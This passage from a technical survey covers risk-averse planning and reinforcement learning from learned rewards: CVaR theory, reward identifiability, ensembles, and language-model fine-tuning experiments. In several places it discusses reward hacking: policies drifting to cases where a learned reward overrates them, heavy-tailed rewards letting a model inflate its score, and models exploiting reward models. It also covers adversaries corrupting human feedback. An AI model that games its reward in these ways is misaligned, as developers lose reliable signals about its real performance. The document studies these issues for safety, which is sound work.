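The probabilities behind the risk measure are also uncertain. In March 2014, the estimated chance of a power shortage in the Southeast that year was 39.5% using scenarios that accounted for the recent dry months, and 6.4% using scenarios that did not. Maceira recommended relying on the scenarios without the recent trend, because such extreme conditions had few precedents in the historical data. The government decided against rationing, and by July both estimates were below 2%. That outcome doesn't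 show which estimate was right in March. Any error in either set of scenarios would have affected the CVaR calculated from it.

Repeated recalibration makes the record harder to interpret because the model often changed along with the settings. One reason CMSE gave for keeping 15/40 in 2027 was that a stable setting would make the effects of earlier changes easier to observe.

Recalibration also interrupts time consistency, which requires fixed settings. A plan made in 2022 covered the next five years using that year's settings, but Brazil changed them in 2023 and again in 2025. The operator could therefore abandon part of the plan even if river flows were exactly as expected.

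### Robots underground

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), Majumdar and Pavone argued that a robot's risk measure should satisfy a set of axioms that includes the four coherence properties. They discussed time consistency as a further requirement for tasks with many steps.

*STEP* (Dixit, 2023) describes a navigation system for wheeled and legged robots in unknown terrain. The system maps the ground, uses CVaR to estimate how badly a crossing could go, and plans a route that limits this risk. The team tested it in a cave, a mine and the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US contest for robots that explore underground.

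An earlier paper on the system, also called *STEP* (2021), reports that a four-legged robot explored the whole of a lava tube in California without human control, walking 420 metres in 24 minutes. In an abandoned subway, the risk map led a wheeled robot's planner to treat a low pile of metal as something to avoid where possible, though the robot could probably have driven over it.

The trials show that a robot can calculate CVaR fast enough to navigate by it. The mapping software typically used about one processor core. But a few successful runs can't show how often the robot would fall, or whether nesting the risk measure over the steps of a route works better than a simpler use of CVaR. Like Brazil's planners, the team also kept a safeguard outside the risk measure. The robot had recovery manoeuvres for situations the plan didn't cover.

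## Theory for learned rewards: which guarantees survive

The guarantees for nested measures and per-step penalties assume that the planner knows the true reward of every step. If it uses a learned reward, most of these guarantees still hold as long as the learned reward is close to the true one in every case. Fewer hold if the error is small only on average, or if the reward was learned from people's judgments of whole episodes and never of single steps.

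### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose the learned reward $\hat r$ differs from the true reward $r$ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state, action and next state. For any policy in an undiscounted task with $T$ steps, let $V_t$ be its nested value from step $t$ onwards under the true reward, and $\hat V_t$ its nested value under the learned one. The two starting values differ by at most $T\varepsilon$.

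The proof works backwards. After the last step, both values are zero. Now suppose that the values at step $t+1$ differ by at most $(T-t)\varepsilon$ in every state. Adding the reward of step $t$ gives, in every case,

$$\hat r + \hat V_{t+1} \ \le\ r + V_{t+1} + (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon.$$

A monotone one-step measure $\rho$ preserves this inequality, and translation invariance lets the sure amount on the right pass through unchanged:

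$$\rho(\hat r + \hat V_{t+1}) \ \le\ \rho(r + V_{t+1}) + (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon.$$

Swapping the two rewards gives the same limit in the other direction. At the first step the limit is $T\varepsilon$.

The CVaR level does not appear in this bound, so a very cautious planner is as safe from small uniform errors as a risk-neutral one. The planner also loses at most $2T\varepsilon$ by using the learned reward to choose a policy, because that reward may overrate the chosen policy by up to $T\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by the same amount. With ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the maximum loss is 0.02. The bound also holds for static CVaR and the entropic measure, because the return changes by at most $T\varepsilon$.

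Variance is not monotone, so a per-step variance penalty needs a different argument. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, and the error $\hat r - r$ has a standard deviation of at most $\varepsilon$. So if a step's true reward has standard deviation $\sigma$, its measured variance is wrong by at most $\varepsilon(2\sigma + \varepsilon)$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the total error over ten steps is at most about 0.02.

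Time consistency survives errors of any size in the learned reward, but only in a weak sense. A plan that is optimal for a fixed learned reward stays optimal for that reward later, so the agent keeps to its plan even when it is bad. If developers retrain the reward between steps, the agent may change its plan.

### When the error is small only on average

Developers can rarely check every case. They usually measure the average error on a sample, and a risk measure can give the badly scored cases much more weight than the sample did. CVaR at level $\alpha$ can count a case at up to $1/\alpha$ times its probability, so an average error of $e$ in the next outcome can change the one-step value by up to $e/\alpha$. *RA-PbRL* includes this one-step bound as a lemma. Each earlier step can multiply the error by $1/\alpha$ again. If $e_t$ is the average size of the error at step $t$ under the agent's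 policy, then

$$|\hat V_1 - V_1| \ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha^{-t}\, e_t.$$

The growth can be this large in practice. Suppose an agent goes through ten fair coin tosses and receives a reward of −1 if all ten land tails, and 0 otherwise. The learned reward is always 0, so it is wrong in one case out of 1,024 and its average error is about 0.001.

| Criterion | True value | Value under the learned reward |
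|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.001 | 0 |
| Static CVaR at 1/2 | −0.002 | 0 |
| Nested CVaR at 1/2 | −1 | 0 |

Nested CVaR at level 1/2 treats tails as certain at every step, so its value depends entirely on the one case that the learned reward gets wrong. A milder level reduces the problem. At level 0.8, the largest possible factor over ten steps is about 9, compared with 1,024 at level 1/2.

During training, the agent may also move towards cases that were rare in the sample. Suppose one action appears in 1 of 10,000 test cases and the learned reward overrates only that action, by 10. The average error is 0.001, but an agent that always takes this action gets a score that is wrong by 10 every time. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, identify this shift as the main reason why a reward with low test error can lead to a policy far worse than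 the best one. They also prove that a low enough test error guarantees a good policy, but it is hard for a developer to know how low that is for the data at hand.

### What comparisons of whole episodes leave open

A common way to learn a reward is to show people two episodes and ask which is better. The usual model of their answers, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person prefers episode A to episode B with probability

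$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the two returns matters, so the answers carry no direct information about how each return was spread over the steps.

To see how much freedom this leaves, choose any number $\Phi_t(s)$ for each state and time, called a potential, and change the step rewards to

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t).$$

In an undiscounted sum, every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the new return is $G + \Phi_{T+1}(s_{T+1}) - \Phi_1(s_1)$. If every episode starts in the same state and the final potential is the same everywhere, all returns change by the same constant, which cancels in every comparison. No number of answers can then distinguish $r'$ from $r$.

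*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the converse for discounted tasks that never end. Unlimited comparisons with a known noise model of this kind determine the reward except for such potentials and the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach.

Nested values survive this freedom. Let $k$ be the constant final potential. The claim is that the new value is $V'_t(s) = V_t(s) - \Phi_t(s) + k$, which holds after the last step because both sides are zero. If it holds at step $t+1$, then $\Phi_{t+1}$ cancels inside the one-step measure:

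$$V'_t(s) = \rho\big(r_t + \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t(s) + V_{t+1} - \Phi_{t+1} + k\big) = V_t(s) - \Phi_t(s) + k.$$

All actions available in a state have the same potential subtracted, so the agent ranks them as before.

*RA-PbRL* reaches the same conclusion by another route, proving that a nested value depends only on the total reward of each possible episode. The paper also criticises an earlier method because it splits the total into step rewards, and the split is probably not unique. That criticism is much more serious for per-step penalties than for nested values, because the paper's own lemma implies that every correct split gives the same nested value.

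The van's two-leg round shows why. Suppose the true reward is 10 on each leg, and the next state records the result of a coin toss during the first leg, which has no other effect. Set the potential to 20 after heads and −20 after tails. The changed rewards are 30 and then −10 after heads, and −10 and then 30 after tails. These are the rewards from the earlier coin-toss round, so the return is still 20 but the volatility rises from 0 to 800. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the agent values this round at 12 and would swap it for one with a sure total of 13, giving up 7 to avoid swings that are absent from the true reward. The opposite error is also possible. If the true rewards swing between 30 and −10, a learned reward of 10 per leg fits every comparison and reduces the penalty to zero.

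Potentials of $\pm c$ would give a volatility of $2c^2$, so comparisons of whole days put no upper limit on the measured volatility. They do imply a lower limit of $\mathrm{Var}(G)/T$ in tasks of fixed length, by the earlier bound on the variance of the return.

Learned rewards may also have the wrong scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that adding a potential and multiplying the step rewards by a positive number amounts to rescaling the return and adding a constant. If people answer more consistently than the noise model assumes, the learned rewards may be twice as large as they should be. Doubling the rewards doesn't change the best plan under nested CVaR, because nested CVaR is positively homogeneous, but with a squared penalty it has the same effect as doubling the penalty's weight.

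If people never make mistakes, we learn even less from their answers, which give only the order of the returns. Returns of 0, 2 and 6 have the same order as 0, 5 and 6, but a risk-neutral agent would prefer a 50-50 gamble between 0 and 6 to a sure 2 and not to a sure 5.

### When labels for single steps help

Skalse and colleagues also consider comparisons between fragments of episodes, including single steps and empty fragments. With unlimited data and the same noise model, these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. In the van example, asking people to compare the first leg after heads with the first leg after tails would be enough. They should split evenly if both legs are worth 10, and agree almost unanimously if the legs are worth 30 and −10.

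This works only if people judge each step by itself. Someone rating a move in a long task may instead judge how much it improved the chances of success. If $V$ is the expected remaining return, such a rating equals $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the true reward plus a change in potential. Such ratings change what the volatility measures. Given what has happened so far, each rating has an expected value of zero, so ratings at different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up to exactly the variance of the return.

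For some operators that would be an improvement. In the earlier example with two identical steps of ±1, the ordinary per-step penalty was 2, although the variance of the return was 4. Ratings based on prospects would be +2 or −2 at the first step and 0 at the second, which gives a penalty of 4, equal to the variance. They would also remove the penalty from the van's coin-toss round, whose return never varies. Developers therefore need to tell labellers which question to answer. Ratings of prospects become outdated when the agent's policy changes, because the expected remaining return changes too.

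Expert demonstrations are less informative about risk than comparisons are. Skalse and colleagues model an expert who usually takes the action with the highest expected value but sometimes makes mistakes. Such behaviour reveals only an action's average reward over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to one of two equally likely states and always has a reward of 5. Learned rewards of 15 and −5 for the two states would fit the demonstrations equally well, but CVaR at 1/2 would fall from 5 to −5 and the variance would rise from 0 to 100.

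*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for demonstrations in fixed-length tasks, where the reward depends only on the state and action and the potential must be zero after the last step. The potential cancels on average but not along each path, so nested values can change too.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Determines nested values? | Determines the variance of each step? |
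|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of whole episodes, known noise | Yes, up to a constant | No |
| Comparisons of fragments and single steps, known noise | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a risk-neutral expert | No | No |

### Variation that the reward model misses

A variance penalty can also favour the actions that a learned reward scores least accurately. Suppose an action has a true reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and −100 otherwise, but the learned reward is 1 in both cases, so the action's measured variance is 0. Its true variance is $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 101^2 \approx 101$, and its true mean is −0.01. If the penalty is large enough, the agent will prefer this action to a gamble that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability and that the learned reward scores correctly.

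| Action | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance | CVaR at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble on 0 or 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden disaster, learned reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden disaster, true reward | −0.01 | 101 | −50.5 | −1.02 |

A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble because its mean is higher. With a penalty weight above 1/4, the agent switches to the action with the hidden disaster. An agent that maximises CVaR at 1/2 also chooses that action, so in this example caution makes the agent less safe.

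Removing the bias from the learned reward would not solve this. Suppose the reward model gives the correct average for every group of cases that it cannot tell apart. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat r) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid \text{group})\big].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the measured variance is at most the true variance. In the example, an unbiased reward model would score the action at −0.01 every time, which gives the right mean but no variance. Coarser groups lose more variance. Random errors in the scores, by contrast, add variance that the true rewards do not have.

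The adversary in the dual form of nested CVaR cannot expose the disaster either. It changes the probabilities of the next states but not their rewards, so if every outcome scores 1, including the disaster, the average is still 1.

### Caution about the reward itself

A planner can instead treat the reward function as uncertain. Developers often do this with an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained separately, and lower an action's reward when the models disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the scores are versions of one formula,

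$$\tilde r = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln E\big[e^{-\theta r}\big],$$

where the average is over the possible rewards of a single answer. This is the entropic measure again, applied to doubt about the reward and not to chance in the environment. Its two extremes are the average score and the lowest score. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula equals $\mu - \theta\sigma^2/2$, which is a variance penalty. This variance measures disagreement about one answer, so it is not the same as reward volatility.

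The penalty is only an approximation when the scores do not follow a normal distribution. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 5 and two score it at 0:

| $\theta$ | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.54 | −2.00 |

In the last row, the penalty gives a lower score than any of the ten models did. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because with so few scores the exact formula is sensitive to a single low one. But the variance is also hard to estimate, and by their calculation its typical relative error with five models is 71%. They suggest setting $\theta$ from the weight that training already puts on staying close to the original language model, but this link is a simplification that the theory does not require.

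Disagreement between the models is useful only if it is larger where they are wrong. If all ten score the hidden disaster at 1, every version of the formula also gives 1. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles can share the same failures, and that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. They also point out that standard training discards information about confidence by treating a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label.

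A reward model that overrates an action will also usually overrate it every time the agent takes it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model overrates an action by 1, and the agent takes that action ten times. If the errors were independent, the total error would have a variance of 0.9. Because the model is either right on all ten steps or wrong on all ten, the variance is 9. Adding up per-step penalties leaves out most of this risk.

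Being pessimistic about each step separately can instead be too cautious. Suppose one candidate reward function gives 0 and then 2, while another gives 2 and then 0. The total is 2 under both, but a planner that assumes the lower reward at each step calculates a total of 0. The nested adversary causes the same problem when the uncertainty is about one fixed fact. The solution is to calculate the whole episode's return under each candidate function before combining the results, which requires the planner to keep track of several running totals.

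*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain, and a rule for stopping training before further optimisation of the learned reward lowers the true one. A worst-case score is a safe estimate only if the set of candidate reward functions contains the true reward or one that is at least as pessimistic about the chosen policy. Maximising the worst case can also make actions less repeatable. If one candidate gives 1 for the left road and 0 for the right, and another gives the reverse, always taking the same road has a worst case of 0. Choosing at random with equal probability has an expected reward of 1/2 under both candidates.

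### Guarantees for learning from comparisons

Some theorems guarantee that a risk-averse agent can learn from human comparisons, by bounding its regret under the true reward. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, study nested CVaR, which they call iterated CVaR. After each episode, a person compares what the agent did with one fixed reference episode. The agent then keeps only the reward functions and transition probabilities that fit the data, and follows the plan that scores highest under the most favorable of them.

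Over $K$ episodes of $T$ steps, their limit on the regret grows roughly as

$$\alpha^{-(T+1)/2}\,\sqrt{K},$$

multiplied by terms for the length of the task and the complexity of the possible rewards and transitions. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. At $\alpha = 1/2$ with ten steps, guaranteeing a given average takes about 2,000 times as many episodes as the same formula requires at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor is $10^{11}$. Chen and colleagues also prove that growth of this kind is unavoidable in general, even for an agent that knows the rewards and has to learn only the transitions.

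The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a sum of step rewards and belongs to a known class of functions. It also assumes that the rule for turning reward differences into answers is known, and that a larger difference always changes the odds of the answer by at least some minimum amount. If no function in the class can reflect the hidden disaster, the first assumption fails and the theorem guarantees nothing about that disaster.

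*RA-PbRL* assumes that the total is a weighted sum of known features of the whole episode, so the total need not be a sum of step rewards. Its limit for nested measures contains only one factor of $1/\alpha$, but it also grows when some states or features are rare. For example, a state that requires ten coin tosses to land a particular way may occur only once in 1,024 episodes. *RA-PbRL* proves that this dependence on rarity is unavoidable in some problems. Its limit for static measures does not contain the rarity terms.

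The paper also objects that a fixed reference never improves, so regret keeps growing if it counts both episodes in each comparison. But in Chen and colleagues' algorithm, the agent produces the reference once and reuses the record. The objection matters only if the operator has to repeat the reference behaviour for every comparison.

People may also give wrong answers, or someone may tamper with them. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow an adversary to reverse up to $C$ answers after seeing the correct ones. Their agent maximises static CVaR and gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features. It sets each weight before receiving the answer, so the adversary cannot influence it. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, the main terms in the regret limit are

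$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

where $d$ is the number of reward features and $\kappa$ is the least sensitivity of the answers to a difference in reward. Reversed answers are more harmful when the agent is more cautious. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.05 doubles the first term but quadruples the second, because an adversary can concentrate its errors on the few bad episodes that determine CVaR.

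The theorem assumes that step rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the agent knows an upper limit on $C$, and that it can solve the planning problem exactly. The guarantee is most useful when wrong answers are rare. If people consistently misjudge 1% of episodes, $C$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the second term's per-episode average no longer shrinks.

Ni and Lai tested the method with simulated answers on a two-step problem with nine options, using 6,000 episodes, $\alpha = 0.2$ and 20 reversed answers. With known transitions, the method's total regret averaged about 2,600 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that weighted every answer equally. A simpler method that ignored tampering sometimes had lower regret than either, but its estimates were unreliable. With 80 reversed answers, its range of plausible rewards excluded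 the true reward in every trial.

### Learned rewards with extreme values

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually limit how far it can move from the original model, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, under the new model, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Some learned rewards have heavy tails, meaning that extremely high scores are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. For these rewards, even a tight limit on KL divergence does not prevent the average score from becoming arbitrarily large.

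Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above $M$ is $e^{-\sqrt{M}}$. The new model behaves like the original except that, with probability $p$, it gives an answer that scores above $M$. Its KL divergence from the original is then at most $p\sqrt{M}$, while its average score rises by about $pM$.

| $M$ | $p$ | KL divergence, at most | Rise in average score | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
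| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 | 982 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 9,977 |

The last column shows the Rényi divergence, an alternative measure of change that penalises large probability ratios much more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a fixed limit on this divergence does limit the rise in the average score if the tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-(M/c)^k}$ for some positive $c$ and $k$. The largest possible rise then grows as the power $1/k$ of the divergence plus a constant, so for tails like those in the table it grows as a square.

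They prove a similar limit for best-of-$n$ selection, in which the original model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The limit grows as $(\ln n)^{1/k}$. With $k = 1/2$, going from 16 answers to 256 doubles the logarithm and roughly quadruples the main term.

Both results concern the learned reward, so they limit how far a model can inflate its score but do not show that its answers improve. If the true reward of the original model's answers has similar tails, applying the first theorem to the true reward with its sign reversed also limits how far the average true reward can fall. However, this limit is loose and stays above zero even if the model does not change.

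## Experiments with language models trained on learned rewards

The best current language models almost always get the same result when they answer an easy question several times. Agents that work through many steps are less steady, and often succeed at a task in one run but fail in the next. Most experiments with risk-averse training have aimed to make a model's worst responses less harmful rather than to make its results steadier.

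### How steady current models are from run to run

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 sets of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strictest score, which requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a set, or 16 in all. The table shows five of the 18 models. Its third column, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of questions on which four tries would include both right and wrong answers.

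| Model | Right on one try | Mixed results in four tries | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 2.3% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 6.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 24.5% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra rarely gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others, so most of its failures are on questions it gets wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions a model never answered correctly, and the other half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

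Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so these scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. More reasoning before answering also made the models steadier. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% on the strictest measure at low effort and 68% at its highest effort.

Agents that work through many steps vary more from run to run. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests them on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, where 12 models attempted 73 tasks three times each. In 31% of the 876 combinations of model and task, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Two models had almost the same success rate, about 59%, but one completed 51% of the tasks in all three runs and the other only 43%. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in another run of the same task,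 so the failures were often not due to a lack of knowledge.

Average success rates hide most of this variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the success rates of two tool-using agents had standard deviations of only 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points across three complete reruns. But an agent with an even chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, even though any two of its runs would disagree on about half of the tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that use websites.

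Results can vary more on longer tasks. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent tested a car's infotainment system by running six scenarios five times each. Its results were identical across runs in scenarios with one to three steps and less stable in those with more than seven. The agent never reached conflicting verdicts, but some runs ended in an error before it reached any verdict.

Rabanser and colleagues found in early 2026 that, over two years, new models had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Variation matters more in some tasks than in others. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) reports that a company's document-search system gave answers with similar meanings but different wording, which many users would accept.

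### Penalising disagreement between runs

Even when an agent always chooses the most probable next word, rounding differences in the hardware or a change in a tool's output can send two runs in different directions, as Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*. They therefore train agents on a learned penalty for such divergence.

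The method compares two independent runs from the same state $s$. At each step, a classifier sets the disagreement $d$ between the two actions to 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. The penalty is the expected discounted total,

$$U(s) = E\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, d(a_t, a'_t)\Big].$$

A neural network learns to predict this total from the conversation so far, and its predictions serve as a reward for fine-tuning. Like the entropy penalty, this method acts directly on the agent's actions, but it allows the agent to phrase the same action in different ways, which an entropy penalty on the exact words does not.

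A low value of $U$ limits how often runs diverge. For example, if $U$ is 0.1, the probability that two runs have a total disagreement of 1 or more is at most 10%. This bound applies to the true value of $U$, which the network may estimate wrongly. The penalty can also be too strict, because an agent that makes the same two checks in a different order from one run to the next is penalized at both steps, even when the order doesn't matter.

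Abichandani and colleagues tested Qwen models on two benchmarks for tool-using agents, whose scores are separate from the training penalty. They measured consistency by dividing the standard deviation of a performance score by its mean, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. This ratio fell in seven of eight model-benchmark combinations, by up to 31% on one benchmark and 51% on the other. Task progress improved in all eight.

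Some of the apparent gain in consistency may come from better average performance. If the mean rises by a quarter and the standard deviation stays the same, the coefficient of variation falls by a fifth.

### CVaR applied to whole responses

Recent work on risk-averse fine-tuning builds on a method that Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024. It applies static CVaR to each response as a whole. For each prompt, the method samples several responses, ranks them by learned reward and updates the model using the lowest-scoring ones. The reward includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

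The 2024 method needs a separate model for each CVaR level. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes the level as an input. They use the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[\max(\eta - Z,\, 0)\big]\Big\},$$

where the best $\eta$ is the cut-off for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. One network learns this cut-off while the language model learns to respond.

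The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and further tests used models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to continue film reviews positively, to continue prompts without toxic language, and to avoid harmful responses. For each task, a learned classifier or cost model provided the reward and also scored the results.

The clearest evidence about caution comes from the comparison models, trained separately with the 2024 method. The table shows results for models trained at CVaR levels of 0.1 and 0.9. Higher scores are better.

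| Task | Worst 20%, trained at 0.1 | Worst 20%, trained at 0.9 | Worst 80%, trained at 0.1 | Worst 80%, trained at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxicity | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

More cautious training improved the worst responses in all three tasks. It lowered the broader average for film reviews, as the theory predicts, although the review scores had standard deviations of about 0.25 across five random seeds. In the harm task, the cautious model was better even over the worst 80% of responses. A well-trained model at level 0.9 should be close to the best on that measure, so the training at that level was probably imperfect.

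The single adjustable model scored almost as well as the separate ones. At a level of 0.2, it scored 8.54 for avoiding harm, compared with 8.58 for a model trained at that level. Stating the desired level in the prompt, without any training, gave a score of only 0.98.

Liu and colleagues also had another language model rate the responses for safety. The separately trained models won 49% to 56% of comparisons with the adjustable one, so the two approaches were about equally safe by this measure. This judge played no part in training, but the researchers used it only to count wins, so the evidence about the worst responses comes entirely from the reward models used in training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement and that a language model may learn to exploit them.

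### Comparing the whole distribution of harm

Safe RLHF maximises learned helpfulness under a limit on average learned harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative, RAD, which compares the new model's distribution of harm with that of the starting model. RAD aims for stochastic dominance, meaning that the new model is no more likely than the starting model to exceed any given level of harm.

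Let $Q_0(q)$ be the harm score that a fraction $q$ of the starting model's responses fall below, and let $Q(q)$ be the same for the new model. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_0(q) - Q(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where $w$ determines how much each part of the distribution counts. Putting all the weight on the most harmful responses gives a version based on CVaR.

This requirement counts improvements but not deteriorations, so meeting it does not guarantee dominance. Suppose half of the starting model's responses have a harm score of 0 and half have a score of 10. A new model with scores of −20 and 15 improves the better half by 20. With equal weights, the left-hand side is 10, which meets the requirement of $\kappa = 10$ even though the worst responses have become more harmful. With weight only on the worst half, the left-hand side would be 0 and the new model would fail the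 requirement. Chittepu and colleagues say that deteriorations typically approach zero as training nears its end.

Qwen2.5-3B was fine-tuned three times with each of seven weightings. The cost model used in training classified 55% of the starting model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 88% to 97% for RAD. The version with equal weights reached only 92%. The CVaR version did best. It had a lower harm score in the tail than Safe RLHF, but its average harm was higher and its responses got lower helpfulness scores from the reward model.

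GPT-4o-mini served as an independent judge, comparing responses to adversarial requests from a separate benchmark. It rated the CVaR version's response better in 29% of cases, Safe RLHF's better in 25%, and the rest as ties. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. A version that gives gradually more weight to worse responses did better, with 30% wins and 21% losses. Here too, the comparison measured how often each version won, not how bad its worst responses were.

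RAD applies a risk measure to whole responses, as Liu and colleagues do, but it pools the responses to all prompts. The tail of the pooled distribution can therefore consist mainly of responses to a few dangerous prompts, whereas the CVaR method considers the worst responses to each prompt separately.

### Rare harm while an agent uses tools

In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out routine requests that may involve a hidden hazard. In one task, the agent has to delete old database tables that another program may still use. It can delete them immediately or check first, which takes extra effort. The reward comes from fixed rules applied to the simulated environment, so the experiment does not test a learned reward.

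In one example, acting immediately gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and −0.5 otherwise, while checking first always gives 0.7. Acting immediately has the higher mean, 0.85, but its value under the entropic measure with $\theta = 2$ is only 0.47, so a planner that uses this measure checks first.

The usual training method, GRPO, runs the same request many times and compares the rewards within that group. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and reinforces behaviour in proportion to the resulting score $z$. Tail-aware post-training, or TAP, converts the scores into weights that grow exponentially as the reward falls:

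$$w_i = \frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}}, \qquad A_i = 1 - n\,w_i.$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes in the group, and $A_i$ is the credit episode $i$ receives. The group of four below uses the rewards from the example.

| Episode | Reward | Credit under GRPO, $z$ | Weight under TAP | Credit under TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately, succeeds | 1 | 0.73 | 0.8% | 0.97 |
| Acts immediately, succeeds | 1 | 0.73 | 0.8% | 0.97 |
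| Checks first | 0.7 | 0.24 | 2.0% | 0.92 |
| Acts immediately, causes harm | −0.5 | −1.70 | 96.5% | −2.86 |

GRPO gives the checking episode a third as much credit as an immediate success. TAP gives the two episodes nearly equal credit because almost all its weight falls on the harmful episode.

In a group without harm, TAP can discourage checking. If the agent acts immediately and succeeds in three episodes but checks first in a fourth, the fourth has the lowest reward. TAP gives it −2.89, compared with −1.73 under GRPO, however small the difference in reward. Dong and colleagues use groups of 32, which are more likely to include a harmful episode. In two of their three benchmarks, they also make hazards more common during training and reweight the episodes to correct for this.

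Standardising the rewards stops risk aversion from fading as a group's rewards become more alike. But it also means the method does not maximise one fixed entropic measure, because the effective $\theta$ is 2 divided by the group's standard deviation. This $\theta$ is about 3.2 in the table and would be 20 if the standard deviation fell to 0.1.

The table below shows how often agents caused harm in held-out episodes that contained a hazard. The researchers created the SafeTask benchmark and adapted CAPE-Bench.

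| Model | SafeTask, before | SafeTask, GRPO | SafeTask, TAP | CAPE-Bench, before | CAPE-Bench, GRPO | CAPE-Bench, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% | 50.6% | 98.6% | 25.4% |

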